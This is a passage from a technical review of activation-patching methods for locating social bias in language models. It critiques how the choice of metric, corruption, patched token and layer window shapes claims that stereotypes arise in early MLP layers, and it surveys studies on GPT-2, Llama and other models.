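| −0.50 to 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 2.00 to 3.00 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.07 |

So a layer that makes the same contribution on every prompt would look more than twice as important on a prompt where the pronouns are evenly matched as on the sentence about the man. The starting point also depends on the corruption. Noise tends to leave the model near the middle of the curve, while a swap to "man" puts it at the flat end, so part of any difference between the two corruptions in a probability-based map could come from the shape of the curve.

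Heimersheim and Nanda call probability plots "overly sharp". They patched GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several metrics by layer. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a jump in the probability of the right answer. From about layer 18, the probability stayed close to its maximum. Someone looking only at the probability might conclude that one or two layers supply the answer, even though the model builds it up gradually.

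Prakash and Lee counted reversals, which replaces the curve with a single step. A patch that lowers the logit difference for the nurse prompt from 1.98 to 0.05 removes nearly all of the preference, but counts as a failure because the preference doesn't reverse. On a prompt that starts at 0.05, a patch that lowers the difference by just over 0.05 counts as a success. Heimersheim and Nanda accept all-or-nothing metrics for confirming a hypothesis, but advise against them for exploring a model, because most behaviours have many contributors and no single one is decisive.

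By that standard, the reversals Prakash and Lee produced by patching early MLP layers are stronger evidence than the lack of reversals when they patched late ones.

### Components that oppose the answer

Some components make the model's final answer less likely. In the name-completion task, where "Mary" is the right answer, GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make "Mary" less likely. Zhang and Nanda tested whether they could find these heads by patching. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

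Patching with a word swap found both heads when the metric was the logit difference, but missed one when the metric was the probability of "Mary". That probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. To count as found, a head had to lower it by about 0.027, almost to zero, and the missed head lowered it by only 0.022.

Two variations support this explanation. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise, "Mary" kept an average probability of 0.13, so the opposing heads could lower it by more, and both were detected using probability. When they instead replaced every name in the sentence with an unrelated one, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they could no longer detect either head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

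The nurse example has the same problem. In the run on "The man said that", "she" has a probability of 0.024. With the combined probability of the two pronouns held fixed, a component that raises the logit difference by one unit adds 0.034 to the probability of "she", while one that lowers it by the same amount subtracts only 0.015. The ratio metric is also lopsided. A one-unit shift towards the anti-stereotyped pronoun scores 1.72, and one away from it scores −0.63.

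This matters for bias research because a component that opposes a stereotype is a natural candidate for strengthening. Limisiewicz and colleagues saw hints of such components in the last MLP layers of LLaMA 7B. Their metric was a signed difference between two probabilities, which can register a change in either pronoun's probability. Noising also helps, because "she" starts at 0.224 in the nurse run, so its probability can drop much more.

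### Limits of the logit difference

The logit difference avoids these distortions, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It is also unaffected by any component that raises the logits of all pronouns equally. But it compares only the two words the experimenter picked. After "The nurse said that", about 75% of the probability goes to words other than "she" and "he". A patch that made the model output "they" nearly every time would remove the assumption about gender, yet the logit difference would not change as long as "she" remained about seven times as likely as "he".

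The logit difference can also give a high score to a patch that merely damages the model. The corrupted run on "The man said that" strongly favours "he". Suppose a patch disrupts this run and reduces the probability of each pronoun to 0.1%. The logit difference then moves from −2.57 to 0, and the normalised indirect effect is 2.57 / 4.55 = 0.56. This is close to the helpful layer's 0.61 in the original worked example, although the patch restored no information about nurses.

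Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers, "she" and "he", separately. If the score rises because "she" became more likely, the patch probably carried information about the nurse, but if it rises only because "he" became less likely, the patch may have damaged the model's computation. They also suggest computing several metrics for every patch, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. Where the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

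### Signed and absolute scores for whole sentences

For StereoSet's sentence pairs, Xu and colleagues and Yahia and colleagues both start from the average log probability of a sentence $x$ with $T$ tokens, and take the difference $d$ between the two versions:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad d = s(x_{stereo}) - s(x_{anti})$$

Xu and colleagues used the absolute value of $d$ and treated a larger value as more bias. Yahia and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *BiasEdit*, kept the sign.

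The sign of the metric matters because models often prefer the anti-stereotyped sentence. GPT-2 medium did so on about 34% of the gender pairs and 38% of the race pairs from StereoSet that Xu and colleagues set aside for testing. If the metric takes the absolute value, a strong preference for "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" counts as bias, just as a preference for the same sentence with "soft" does.

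A model's general preference for certain words can make the absolute value of $d$ misleading. In an invented example, the anti-stereotyped word is much more common in English, so $d$ is −1.0 with no information about the group. The demographic word raises $d$ to −0.7 because the model has learned the stereotype. Adding noise to that word returns $d$ to −1.0. The signed total effect is 0.3, which is exactly the stereotype's contribution. But the absolute value rises from 0.7 to 1.0, so the noise seems to increase the bias, and restoring an activation that carries the stereotype seems to reduce it.

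A signed difference between the two runs cancels any preference that is the same in both, including one created by averaging over tokens. Suppose two sentences have the same total log probability of −40, but one has 10 tokens and the other has 11 because the tokenizer splits its target word in two. Their averages are −4.00 and −3.64. The longer sentence therefore scores 0.36 higher, a gap larger than the average gender preference that Yahia and colleagues measured in any of their base models. This gap would inflate or deflate the clean score, but it would mostly cancel in the total effect.

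One advantage of absolute values is that they may still show that a layer matters when it pushes some pairs towards the stereotype and others away from it, which makes its signed effects cancel in the average. Signed total effects can also be close to zero, and dividing by them gives erratic results. Yahia and colleagues compute the normalised effect from averages over all pairs rather than pair by pair, and leave it out when the absolute value of the total effect is below 0.03. Even above that limit the estimates can be imprecise. For profession in Pythia, where the total effect was 0.042, the 95% confidence interval for the early MLP layers ran from 0.59 to 0.93.

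The trace by Xu and colleagues is therefore best read as showing where the demographic word affects the strength of a preference, regardless of its direction. Taking the absolute value probably didn't create their peak in the early MLP layers, since mixing opposite signs would tend to blur a peak. The signed metric also gave strong early MLP effects in three of the four newer models. But the absolute value doesn't show whether the early layers push GPT-2 medium towards stereotypes or only make it respond to the group.

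### KL divergence and "It's How You Ask"

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's complete output distributions instead of a few chosen words. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence between two output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Zhang and Nanda measure how far a patch brings the output back towards the clean run by subtracting the divergence after patching from the divergence before it. They consider this a reasonable metric for finding circuits. It requires no choice of answer words, and it penalises patches that overshoot as well as those that fall short.

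KL divergence's breadth is a drawback when measuring bias. A patch that made the model prefer "the" to "it" after "The nurse said that" would change the KL divergence without affecting gender. The divergence also doesn't show whether bias increased or decreased, so removing a stereotype and doubling it can produce the same score.

Van Koevering and Field used KL divergence in their August 2026 study of how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct responds to gendered writing styles. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two versions, a women-associated one with more hedges, tag questions and words like "we", and a more direct one. For 1,034 such pairs, the researchers ran the model on the women-associated version, replaced the activations of one layer at a time with those from the more direct version, and measured the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs.

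The average was nearly flat over the first eight of the 28 layers, at 6.4 to 6.6. It then fell slowly, to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the strongest causal contributions are concentrated in layers 0 to 7, but "concentrated" is too strong because the average at layer 22 is still 83% of the highest value.

They also point out that the result agrees with their probes, which distinguished the two styles best at layer 5. But the probes' accuracy was almost as flat across layers. It was 96% at layer 1, 99% at layer 5 and at least 96% in every later layer, so neither curve is evidence for a specific location.

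A flat curve may be partly due to patching many positions at once. If an experimenter replaces the hidden states at every position in a layer, the rest of the model runs as it would on the other prompt, so the output is the same whichever layer is patched. Rewritten prompts rarely have the same length, so the replacement here cannot be complete, and misaligned positions may themselves disrupt the model.

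The divergence of 6.4 also suggests large changes. In the worked example, replacing "nurse" with "man" gives a divergence of about 0.52 when all words other than the two pronouns are grouped together. Counting those words separately could only raise that figure, but 6.4 is still very large for two prompts that ask for the same email.

In one of the study's examples, the direct version asks the model to "schedule a Mid-year review", and the reply opens with the subject line of the email. The other version begins "Let's compose an email together" and asks for a "mid-year appraisal", and the reply opens with "I'd be happy to help". KL divergence registers the different opening and the change from "review" to "appraisal", along with anything related to gender.

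The study's behavioural finding was that women-associated language led to plainer and less formal replies, but the patching experiment measured neither quality. A more direct test would let the model write a full reply under each patch and score its formality and readability with the formulas Van Koevering and Field applied to the unpatched replies.

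## Which token and how many layers are patched

Besides a corruption and a metric, the experimenter has to choose which token to patch and whether to patch one layer or several at once. The claim about early MLPs concerns the effects of patching the lowest layers at the demographic word. Some of the strong effects there result from the design of the experiment and would appear regardless of what the model had learned about nurses.

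### Why the lowest layers at the altered word score high

In the worked example, the clean prompt is "The nurse said that" and the corrupted prompt is "The man said that". Before the first block, the two runs differ only in the embedding at the second position. In the first block, attention at "said" and "that" copies some information from that embedding, so those two positions then differ slightly as well.

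Suppose the experimenter now replaces the hidden state at "man" with the one from "nurse". Tokens can't affect the ones before them, so all subsequent values at that position are the same as in the clean run. Later attention layers that draw on the position receive information about a nurse. The only information about the man that remains is what the first attention layer had already passed to "said" and "that". The patch has undone most of the corruption for the rest of the model, so a high score is almost inevitable.

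If the experimenter instead patches after block 10, ten attention layers have already copied information about the man to other positions, and the clean state can influence only the layers above. After the last block, no layer remains to read this position, so the score is exactly 0. The score at the altered word therefore starts near 1 and falls to 0 in the layers where attention carries the information to other positions. The curve shows when information about the word leaves its position, not where the model associates nurses with women.

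*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged prompts, measures this handover directly. At a given layer, it patches all the altered positions together and then, in a separate run, all the unaltered ones. Attention moves the information at the layers where the first score falls and the second rises. The study patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one. That spacing would be too coarse for the early-MLP claim, which concerns the lowest five or six layers. Patching more layers takes more compute, but an experimenter could save some of it by skipping the positions before the altered word, where *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls patching "pointless".

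Two imaginary models show how little the hidden states reveal about the stereotype itself:

- In model A, the MLP in layer 2 adds "probably female" to the hidden state at "nurse", and attention in layer 20 copies this to the end of the sentence.
- In model B, the lower layers do nothing. Attention in layer 20 copies the bare identity of the word, and an MLP in layer 21 at the last position turns "nurse" into a preference for "she".

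Patching the hidden state at the altered word gives the same curve for both models, with a value of 1 through layer 19 and 0 from layer 20 on, even though only model A fits the early-MLP claim.

### What patching the MLP output adds

Patching MLP outputs distinguishes the two models. In model A, the layer 2 MLP output at "nurse" has a strong effect, while in model B no MLP at that position has any effect. The score isn't fixed in advance either, because the hidden state still contains the embedding of "man" after the MLP output is patched. A high score means that later layers depend on what the MLP added and not just on the embedding.

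This still doesn't show that the MLP computes the stereotype. The MLP in the first block receives little information beyond the word itself. In a hypothetical model C, the first MLP translates every embedding into a format that the other layers can use. For "nurse", the translation would include information about hospitals, uniforms, gender and the noun being singular. This MLP would score high when the experimenter measures pronouns, and equally high on almost any other question about nurses.

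Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, can narrow this down because the patch affects only one chosen component. An experimenter could send the clean output of the first MLP only to the late attention heads that move gender information to the end of the sentence. If the predicted pronoun changed, the MLP's output would already contain gender information in a form those heads can use. If the pronoun changed only when the clean output also passed through the MLPs in layers 2 to 5, those layers would also be necessary.

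### GPT-2's first MLP and a control for it

GPT-2 resembles model C. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined name completion, a task unrelated to stereotypes. Knocking out the first MLP of GPT-2 small reversed the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the first MLP was still the only one that contributed much to the task after fine-tuning, even on deliberately corrupted examples.

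*Copy Suppression* (2023) tests this more directly by deleting the original embedding from GPT-2 small's hidden states just after the first MLP has added its output. Over 3,000 documents, the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The model no longer needed the original embedding by that point, so the paper treats the first MLP as part of an "effective embedding". This may be because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn input words into vectors and final vectors into predictions. The first MLP may have to convert a vector suited to predicting "nurse" into one suited to representing it.

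Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects over the first three layers in their factual-recall plots for GPT-2 XL, which they attribute to the first MLP. They patched five adjacent layers at a time, so the groups centred on layers 0, 1 and 2 all include that MLP, and it can raise the score of all three.

The same arithmetic applies to the trace by Cai and colleagues. Each of their groups of ten layers extends from four below its centre to five above, so every group centred on layers 0 to 4 contains the first MLP. The strong effect they found in the bottom layers of GPT-2 XL might come largely from that MLP, which would have scored highly on any task. This objection applies less to Limisiewicz and colleagues, who restored one MLP at a time and still found an effect across layers 0 to 5 of LLaMA 7B, which the first MLP alone can't explain.

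Yahia and colleagues found low scores in OLMo 2, so not every model depends on its lowest MLPs as heavily as GPT-2 does.

An important MLP can also do something specific to the task. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that MLPs 0 and 9 of GPT-2 small were both highly important for continuing sequences such as months. After MLP 8, the model's provisional answer was the last month in the prompt, and after MLP 9 it was the month that follows. MLP 9 seems to move the sequence forward, whereas the paper suggests that MLP 0 acts as a "further embedding". An importance score alone would not distinguish these two roles.

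To separate them in a bias study, the experimenter can repeat the trace with a question unrelated to the stereotype. Suppose the two words are "nurse" and "mechanic". The first trace uses "The nurse said that" and measures the logit difference between "she" and "he". The second uses "The nurse works in a" and measures the difference between "hospital" and "garage". The swap, the patched position and the patched layers stay the same. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

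| MLP layer patched | "she" against "he" | "hospital" against "garage" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Layer 0 has the highest score for gender, but it scores just as highly for the workplace, so it probably processes the word in general. Layer 4 is a better candidate for the source of the stereotype despite its lower score. But it might handle any gendered noun, including "king", so the experimenter would also need to separate stereotyped from factual gender, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did.

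None of the studies behind the early-MLP claim appears to include this control. Prakash and Lee's experiment with "dishes" comes closest, and its result looks more like model C than model A.

### One word in a persona prompt

In the persona study by Poonia and Jain, which used identities such as "Asian student", patching the first MLP at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. Only one attention layer precedes the first MLP, so the MLP's outputs at other positions hardly differ between the two identities, and patching them replaces values with almost identical ones.

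When all positions were patched, several early MLP layers had large effects, but when only the identity word was patched, the effect dropped off quickly after the first MLP layer. Much of the next few layers' contribution must therefore come from other positions, perhaps "student", after attention has brought the information there. An experimenter who patches only the identity word would miss this and could conclude that the model finishes processing the identity earlier than it does.

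The attention heads that favoured racial identities, mostly in the middle layers, lost much of that focus when Poonia and Jain inserted MLP outputs from the "good student" run. Patching the identity word alone was enough, and for most heads, patching MLP layers beyond the first made little difference. This is better evidence that an early MLP influences later attention than two separate high scores in a map, because changing one component altered the behaviour of another.

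Poonia and Jain also found an unusually large effect in the first attention layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they leave for future work. Yahia and colleagues, who used noise and stereotyped sentences, found strong effects in the same model's lowest attention layers. The two studies used different corruptions and tasks, so the effect probably reflects how this model processes words in general rather than how it handles bias.

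### The word before the answer

High scores at the end of the prompt in the top layers need the same caution. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a small demonstration with 24-layer models on two symbol-sequence tasks. Patching the output of the last block at the position where the model gives its answer restored exactly 100% of the clean logit, which the paper treats as a check that the code works. Patching one block lower was more informative: it restored 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on the other, so the answer was almost complete before the last block.

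Cai and colleagues patched attention and MLP outputs separately at the final word, so their method did not guarantee the strong effects they found in the top attention layers. But they write that high values so close to the output "do not constitute a novel insight", and they present the effect of early MLP layers at mid-sentence tokens as the discovery.

In StereoSet, the stereotyped term usually comes in the middle of a sentence, so Xu et al. and Yahia et al. looked at the token just before it. In "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", this token is "of", where the model predicts "lazy" or "diligent". Both studies measure whole sentences, which makes the top-layer score at "of" easy to interpret. If the two versions have the same number of tokens, everything before "lazy" and "diligent" cancels out because the model assigns those words the same probabilities in both. The remaining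 difference comes from the target word and the words after it. Patching in the clean top-layer state at "of" restores only the probabilities for the target's first token.

The score at "of" in the last layer is the share of the total effect that comes from that one token. It can be well below 1 if noise on "Italy" also changes how likely "people" is after "lazy" compared with "diligent", or if the tokenizer splits the target word. A strong effect in the upper layers at this position shows only that the model has to make its prediction there. The layer where the effect begins is more informative, because it indicates when information about Italy reaches this position.

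### Words of several tokens

So far the demographic word has been a single token. When a tokenizer splits a word like "entrepreneur" into three tokens, the experimenter has to choose which to patch. Most studies of factual recall patch the last one, where attention can already have combined information from all three.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of patching the last and middle tokens of names in factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL. They patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the last token's total by the middle tokens' total.

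| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Patching the last token has by far the largest effect on probability when the corruption is a word swap. When the effect is measured by logit difference, the last token's lead is small with a word swap, and the middle tokens have a larger summed effect with noise. The last token also had the larger effect on probability when different numbers of layers were patched together, and in GPT-J.

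The curve that relates logits to probabilities probably explains part of this. After a swap, the logit difference averaged −6.85, where the right answer has almost no probability. If there were only two possible answers, a patch that raised the difference by 2 would add 3.7 times as much probability as one that raised it by 1. Cai and colleagues used a difference in probabilities to measure the early effect they report at the last token of the occupation. For longer job titles, some of that concentration on the last token may therefore come from the metric.

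When a demographic word has several tokens, Yahia and colleagues patch each token separately and average the scores, so that every sentence counts equally. This lowers the scores of long words. If patching the last of two tokens restores 0.80 and patching the first restores 0.10, the word gets 0.45, even though patching both might restore nearly everything. If words for ethnic groups and nationalities have more tokens on average, this may partly explain why the hidden-state scores in the first layer are lower for race (0.45 to 0.61 in the four base models) than for profession (0.76 to 0.82).

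Patching all the tokens of a word together avoids the problem, but if words are swapped, the replacement must have the same number of tokens. Restricting the experiment to single-token words, as Vig and colleagues and Poonia and Jain did, is simpler, but the effect may then appear in earlier layers than it would with longer words. In the study by Ahsan and colleagues, for example, the effect for disease names peaked in a middle layer.

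An experimenter could easily test this by grouping occupations by their number of tokens and finding the layer with the largest MLP effect in each group. If the peak came at a later layer for occupations with more tokens, it would mark the point where the model has identified the word, regardless of what it then infers about gender.

### Several layers at once

In window patching, the experimenter replaces the outputs of several adjacent layers at once and assigns the joint effect to the middle layer. With a window of three, the score for layer 8 is the effect of patching layers 7, 8 and 9. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten for facts, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used windows of five with the same method.

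Patching several neighbouring layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched each MLP layer alone, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest score from patching a window of layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in Meng and colleagues' work, the peaks for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sums. At a ratio of 1.40, three layers that each restored 0.05 alone would restore 0.21 together instead of 0.15. Across the other metrics, corruptions and window widths they tried, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the highest sum. The highest single-layer effect, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

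Two things may explain why restoring a window of adjacent MLPs has a larger effect than restoring a single one. When the experimenter restores only one MLP, the next one still receives a mostly corrupted hidden state and adds its own corrupted output. Restoring a window replaces that output too, so corrupted information doesn't build up across those layers. The layers may also perform a computation together that none of them can perform alone.

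If the second explanation is right, single-layer patching would miss a real effect. The name-completion task in GPT-2 small suggests that this can happen. Knocking out any one of the later MLPs had little effect, but *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out every MLP except the first brought the logit difference to −1.1, about as damaging as knocking out the first MLP alone. Patching a window of layers is therefore a reasonable way to find a group of layers that matter together, but a poor way to identify one layer.

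Windows also make it harder to tell which layer matters. If a single layer produced the whole effect, every window containing it would score highly, so a window of ten would show a band of about ten strong layers. In the arrangement of Cai and colleagues, a window of ten centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 5, so scores at the edge of the map come from fewer layers than those in the middle.

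The bias studies differ widely in how much of the model they patch at once.

| Study | Model and number of layers | MLP layers patched together | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48), GPT-J (28) | 10 | 21%, 36% |
| Yahia and colleagues | OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Pythia (16), Qwen2.5 (28) | 5, or 7 in Qwen2.5 | 31%, 25% |
| Prakash and Lee | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B (32) | 1, and later 5 | 3%, 16% |
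| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B (32) | 1 | 3% |
| Poonia and Jain | Llama 3.2 1B (16) | 1 | 6% |

When Cai and colleagues report a strong effect at a bottom layer of GPT-J, the patch may have covered more than a third of the model, so their result supports a claim about the lower part of GPT-J but not about any particular layer. Yahia and colleagues list scores for the lowest MLPs that also apply to the first three or four layers together. They reported layer 0 because the hidden state at the demographic word has close to its largest effect there. The design almost guarantees that effect, so it doesn't show where the MLPs matter most.

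Xu and colleagues describe restoring individual layers and don't mention a window in their account of the tracing. If they patched one layer at a time, their peak at layer 5 of GPT-2 medium is well above the first MLP. If they used a window of ten layers, the window around that peak would cover roughly half of the layers below the top four, and it would include the first MLP only if it extended five layers down rather than four.

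Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. For bias, single layers seem to have measurable effects, at least in the LLaMA models and Mistral. An experimenter who needs a window could also repeat the trace without patching the first MLP, to see how much of the score in the bottom layers remains.

Averaging over sentences can also hide differences in which layers have the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one by one. Earlier researchers had chosen layer 6 based on the average trace, but many individual facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. An average over 1,000 sentences about occupations could hide similar differences if, for example, the effect peaks in one layer for "nurse" and another for "entrepreneur".

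## Whether the result repeats with other wordings, groups and languages

The evidence that stereotypes arise in the early MLP layers comes mostly from traces of English sentences about jobs and gender. If stereotypes do arise there, those layers should still stand out when an experimenter rewords the sentence, asks about nationality instead of gender, or writes the prompt in Turkish. Two traces can agree loosely, on the same range of layers, or closely, on the same attention heads or connections between components. Loose agreement is more likely to happen by chance, because the last four layers make up a third of GPT-2 small, while a single head is one of 144.

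### Ranking connections with gradients

Three of the studies that bear on this rank edges. An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one, for example from the first MLP layer to an attention head in layer 5. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, far too many to patch one at a time on every prompt. The experimenters therefore estimate the effect of each patch from gradients. For an activation $a$ and a metric $m$, the estimate is

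$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{clean} - a_{corrupted})$$

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes, measured at its current value. Suppose an activation is a single number that goes from 2 in the corrupted run to 5 in the clean run, and at 2 the metric rises by 0.3 per unit. The estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the metric levels off once the activation passes 3, a real patch would change it by much less. For an edge, the estimate is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once.

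### The same bias in other words

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, ranked edges in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2 7B. For nationality, they used the prompt "Afghan people are so" with 224 nationalities and replaced each one with "Emirati", for which they had seen no bias. For gender, they used the prompt "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" with 320 professions and replaced each one with "broadcaster", the job with the most gender-neutral predictions. Their main metric was the total probability of positive words for nationality, or male words for gender, among the ten most likely next words.

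They then changed the wording and compared the top edges. For nationality, adding "As expected," to the start of the sentence left very little overlap. For gender, they changed the meaning much more, so that the doctor performed a miracle and "everyone praised", but the overlap remained substantial.

The small change to the nationality prompts altered the completions themselves. GPT-2 small leaned towards positive words for 92 nationalities with the short prompt and for 141 with the longer one. In GPT-2 large the number fell from 139 to 69. The lean therefore changed for at least 49 nationalities in the small model and 70 in the large one, so the two rankings partly describe different behaviour. The gender counts barely changed. The altered completions can't be the whole explanation, though, since Llama-2 leaned positive for 216 nationalities with both wordings and Chandna and colleagues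 don't exempt it from the finding.

A small experiment on GPT-2 small, posted on an online forum, compared 20 prompts that imply a person's gender through a name, such as "Alice gave Bob the book because", with 20 that state it, such as "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". Patching one attention head at a time gave a top five for each set. Two heads appeared in both, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9.

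The author then set the five heads from the name prompts to zero. On those prompts, the average logit difference in favour of the right pronoun fell from 0.107 to −0.038. On the stated-gender prompts it ended at 0.359, which the author considers a slight improvement and evidence of separate mechanisms. However, the write-up gives a starting value of 0.574 in one place and implies 0.292 in another. If 0.574 is right, the difference fell on these prompts too, so the heads also matter for stated gender.

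Even without that problem, 20 prompts per set is very few. A logit difference of 0.107 means odds of only 1.1 to 1, and the top five scores for stated gender were nearly equal, so replacing a few prompts could change the list. The experiment also tested only attention heads and ordinary inference about gender, not MLP layers or stereotypes.

### Gender, nationality, and "we" against "they"

Chandna and colleagues found little or no overlap between the top edges for gender bias and those for nationality bias in any of the three models. Within each kind of bias, the edges for opposite directions (positive and negative, or male and female) overlapped heavily, although some of these sets were tiny, with only eight nationalities in the negative set for Llama-2.

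Gender and nationality bias shared the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small. The top edge for gender ran from the embeddings into that layer. For nationality, the top edge ran from the last MLP layer to the output, and the next always ran from the first MLP layer to the second or third. GPT-2 small needs its first MLP layer for almost any task, so we learn little about bias from its presence in both lists.

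In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to another kind of bias. Models tend to continue "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" more positively than the same prompt with "They are so". The researchers used 165 identities in four sentence frames and scored the predicted words with a list of happiness ratings. Both studies report which layers held most of the important edges, and they tested three of the same models.

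| Model (number of layers) | Nationality and gender (Chandna and colleagues) | "We" and "they" (Prama and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12) | 2–6 | From about 4, peak at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 large (36) | 9, 10, 20, 34, 35 | From about 18, peak near 25 |
| Llama-2 7B (32) | 0–11, 30–31 | 16–23, peak near 20 |

In Llama-2, the two sets of layers don't overlap. Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias sits in "certain layers only", but the range they give for Llama-2 covers 14 of its 32 layers.

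The kind of bias may explain the difference, but the studies also used different metrics and corruptions. Chandna and colleagues measured only the probability of positive or male words and swapped in a real word. Prama and colleagues subtracted the probability of negative words from that of positive ones and replaced the identity with the meaningless "abc". Both teams chose the settings under which a small set of top edges came closest to the full model's score. "Consider yourself abc" also hides that the prompt is about a group of people, much as noise can. Changing the replacement word can also change where the effects appear in a model, even when the bias under study stays the same. When Vig and colleagues used the neutral word "person", the effects were spread more evenly across GPT-2 medium.

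Prama and colleagues also compared the top 300 edges for positive completions about "us" with the top 300 for negative completions about "them", then repeated the comparison with randomly chosen edges to work out how much overlap to expect by chance.

| Model | Shared edges | Expected for random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 76% | 0.93% |
| GPT-2 large | 69% | 0.04% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 0.05% |
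| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 0.05% |

They infer that the larger models keep the two directions more separate. The comparison with random edges rules out the objection that a bigger model simply has more edges to choose from, but it doesn't address how much stricter the cut-off is in the larger model. The top 300 edges are about one in 108 in GPT-2 small and one in 1,800 in Llama-3, so in Llama-3 many edges with nearly equal scores could fall on either side of the cut-off. Random edges are also a weak baseline. Some components matter for every task, so two unrelated tasks in the same model would probably share far more than 0.05% of their top edges.

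The gradient-based scores may also make the bias look more concentrated than it is. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 5% of edges cut the gradient-based score by at least 90%, but patching the top 5% reduced the measured bias by only 5.7%, compared with 2.2% for random edges. Keeping only the top 30 edges left a gap of 61% to 86% of the full bias score, depending on the model and the direction. The ranking therefore finds edges that matter more than average, but the bias also depends on many other parts of the model.

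### Whether one circuit can do another's task

Counting shared edges can understate how much two behaviours have in common, because models often have several routes for the same information. *GKnow*, the study of stereotyped and factual gender, adds a more direct test. It finds the smallest set of edges that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour on one kind of prompt, then measures how much of the behaviour that set reproduces on another kind. It also ranks edges more carefully, by averaging the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of relying on one.

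The prompts vary both the clue to gender and the answer required. Some require a pronoun, and the clue is a name ("Mary is nice, isn't"), a noun that is gendered by definition ("The sister is nice, isn't") or a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't"). Others require the model to state the gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for stating a gender recovered on average 77.2% of the behaviour on prompts that require a stated gender and 72.9% on prompts that require a pronoun. The circuit for stating a gender from a stereotyped description fully recovered the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun, while circuits for names transferred worst.

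The model therefore seems to use much the same parts for stereotyped and factual gender. The study found the same with single neurons. Switching off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama cut the expected answer's share from 68% to 47% on stereotyped prompts, and from 91% to 80% on factual ones. This fits the reading that the early layers contribute general gender information at "nurse". However, the circuits contain at least 10,000 edges, some of which probably support any kind of sentence completion. The study did not test the circuits on a task unrelated to gender, which would show how much of the 72.9% is specific to gender.

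The circuits also differ between models. In the middle layers, Llama's circuits run mainly through attention, while OLMo-7B's consist mostly of connections between MLP layers. Yahia and colleagues likewise found a difference between model families, which held for gender, race and profession. A finding about where one model handles gender may therefore not hold for another, even with the same prompts.

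### Four languages and two contrasts

The study by Tumurchuluun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. In one, a grandson and a grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the question asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that one can't tell, because the story doesn't give enough information. With an optional sentence added to explain that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama-3.1-8B picked the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but still picked the grandfather in Dutch.

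The researchers built two pairs of clean and corrupted inputs from such questions:

- In "evidence injection", the clean input includes the extra sentence and the corrupted input leaves it out. The comparison tests where the added evidence changes the answer.
- In "stereotype routing", both inputs contain evidence. It points away from the stereotype in the clean input and towards it in the corrupted one, so here presumably to the grandson and then to the grandfather.

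For each pair, the gradient formula was applied to the whole hidden state after every layer. The metric was the logit of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor. The estimated effects became noticeable at layer 11 of 32 in Llama and at layer 17 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They were largest at the last layer in all three models. In Llama, their average size was 0.394 at that layer and 0.237 over all layers.

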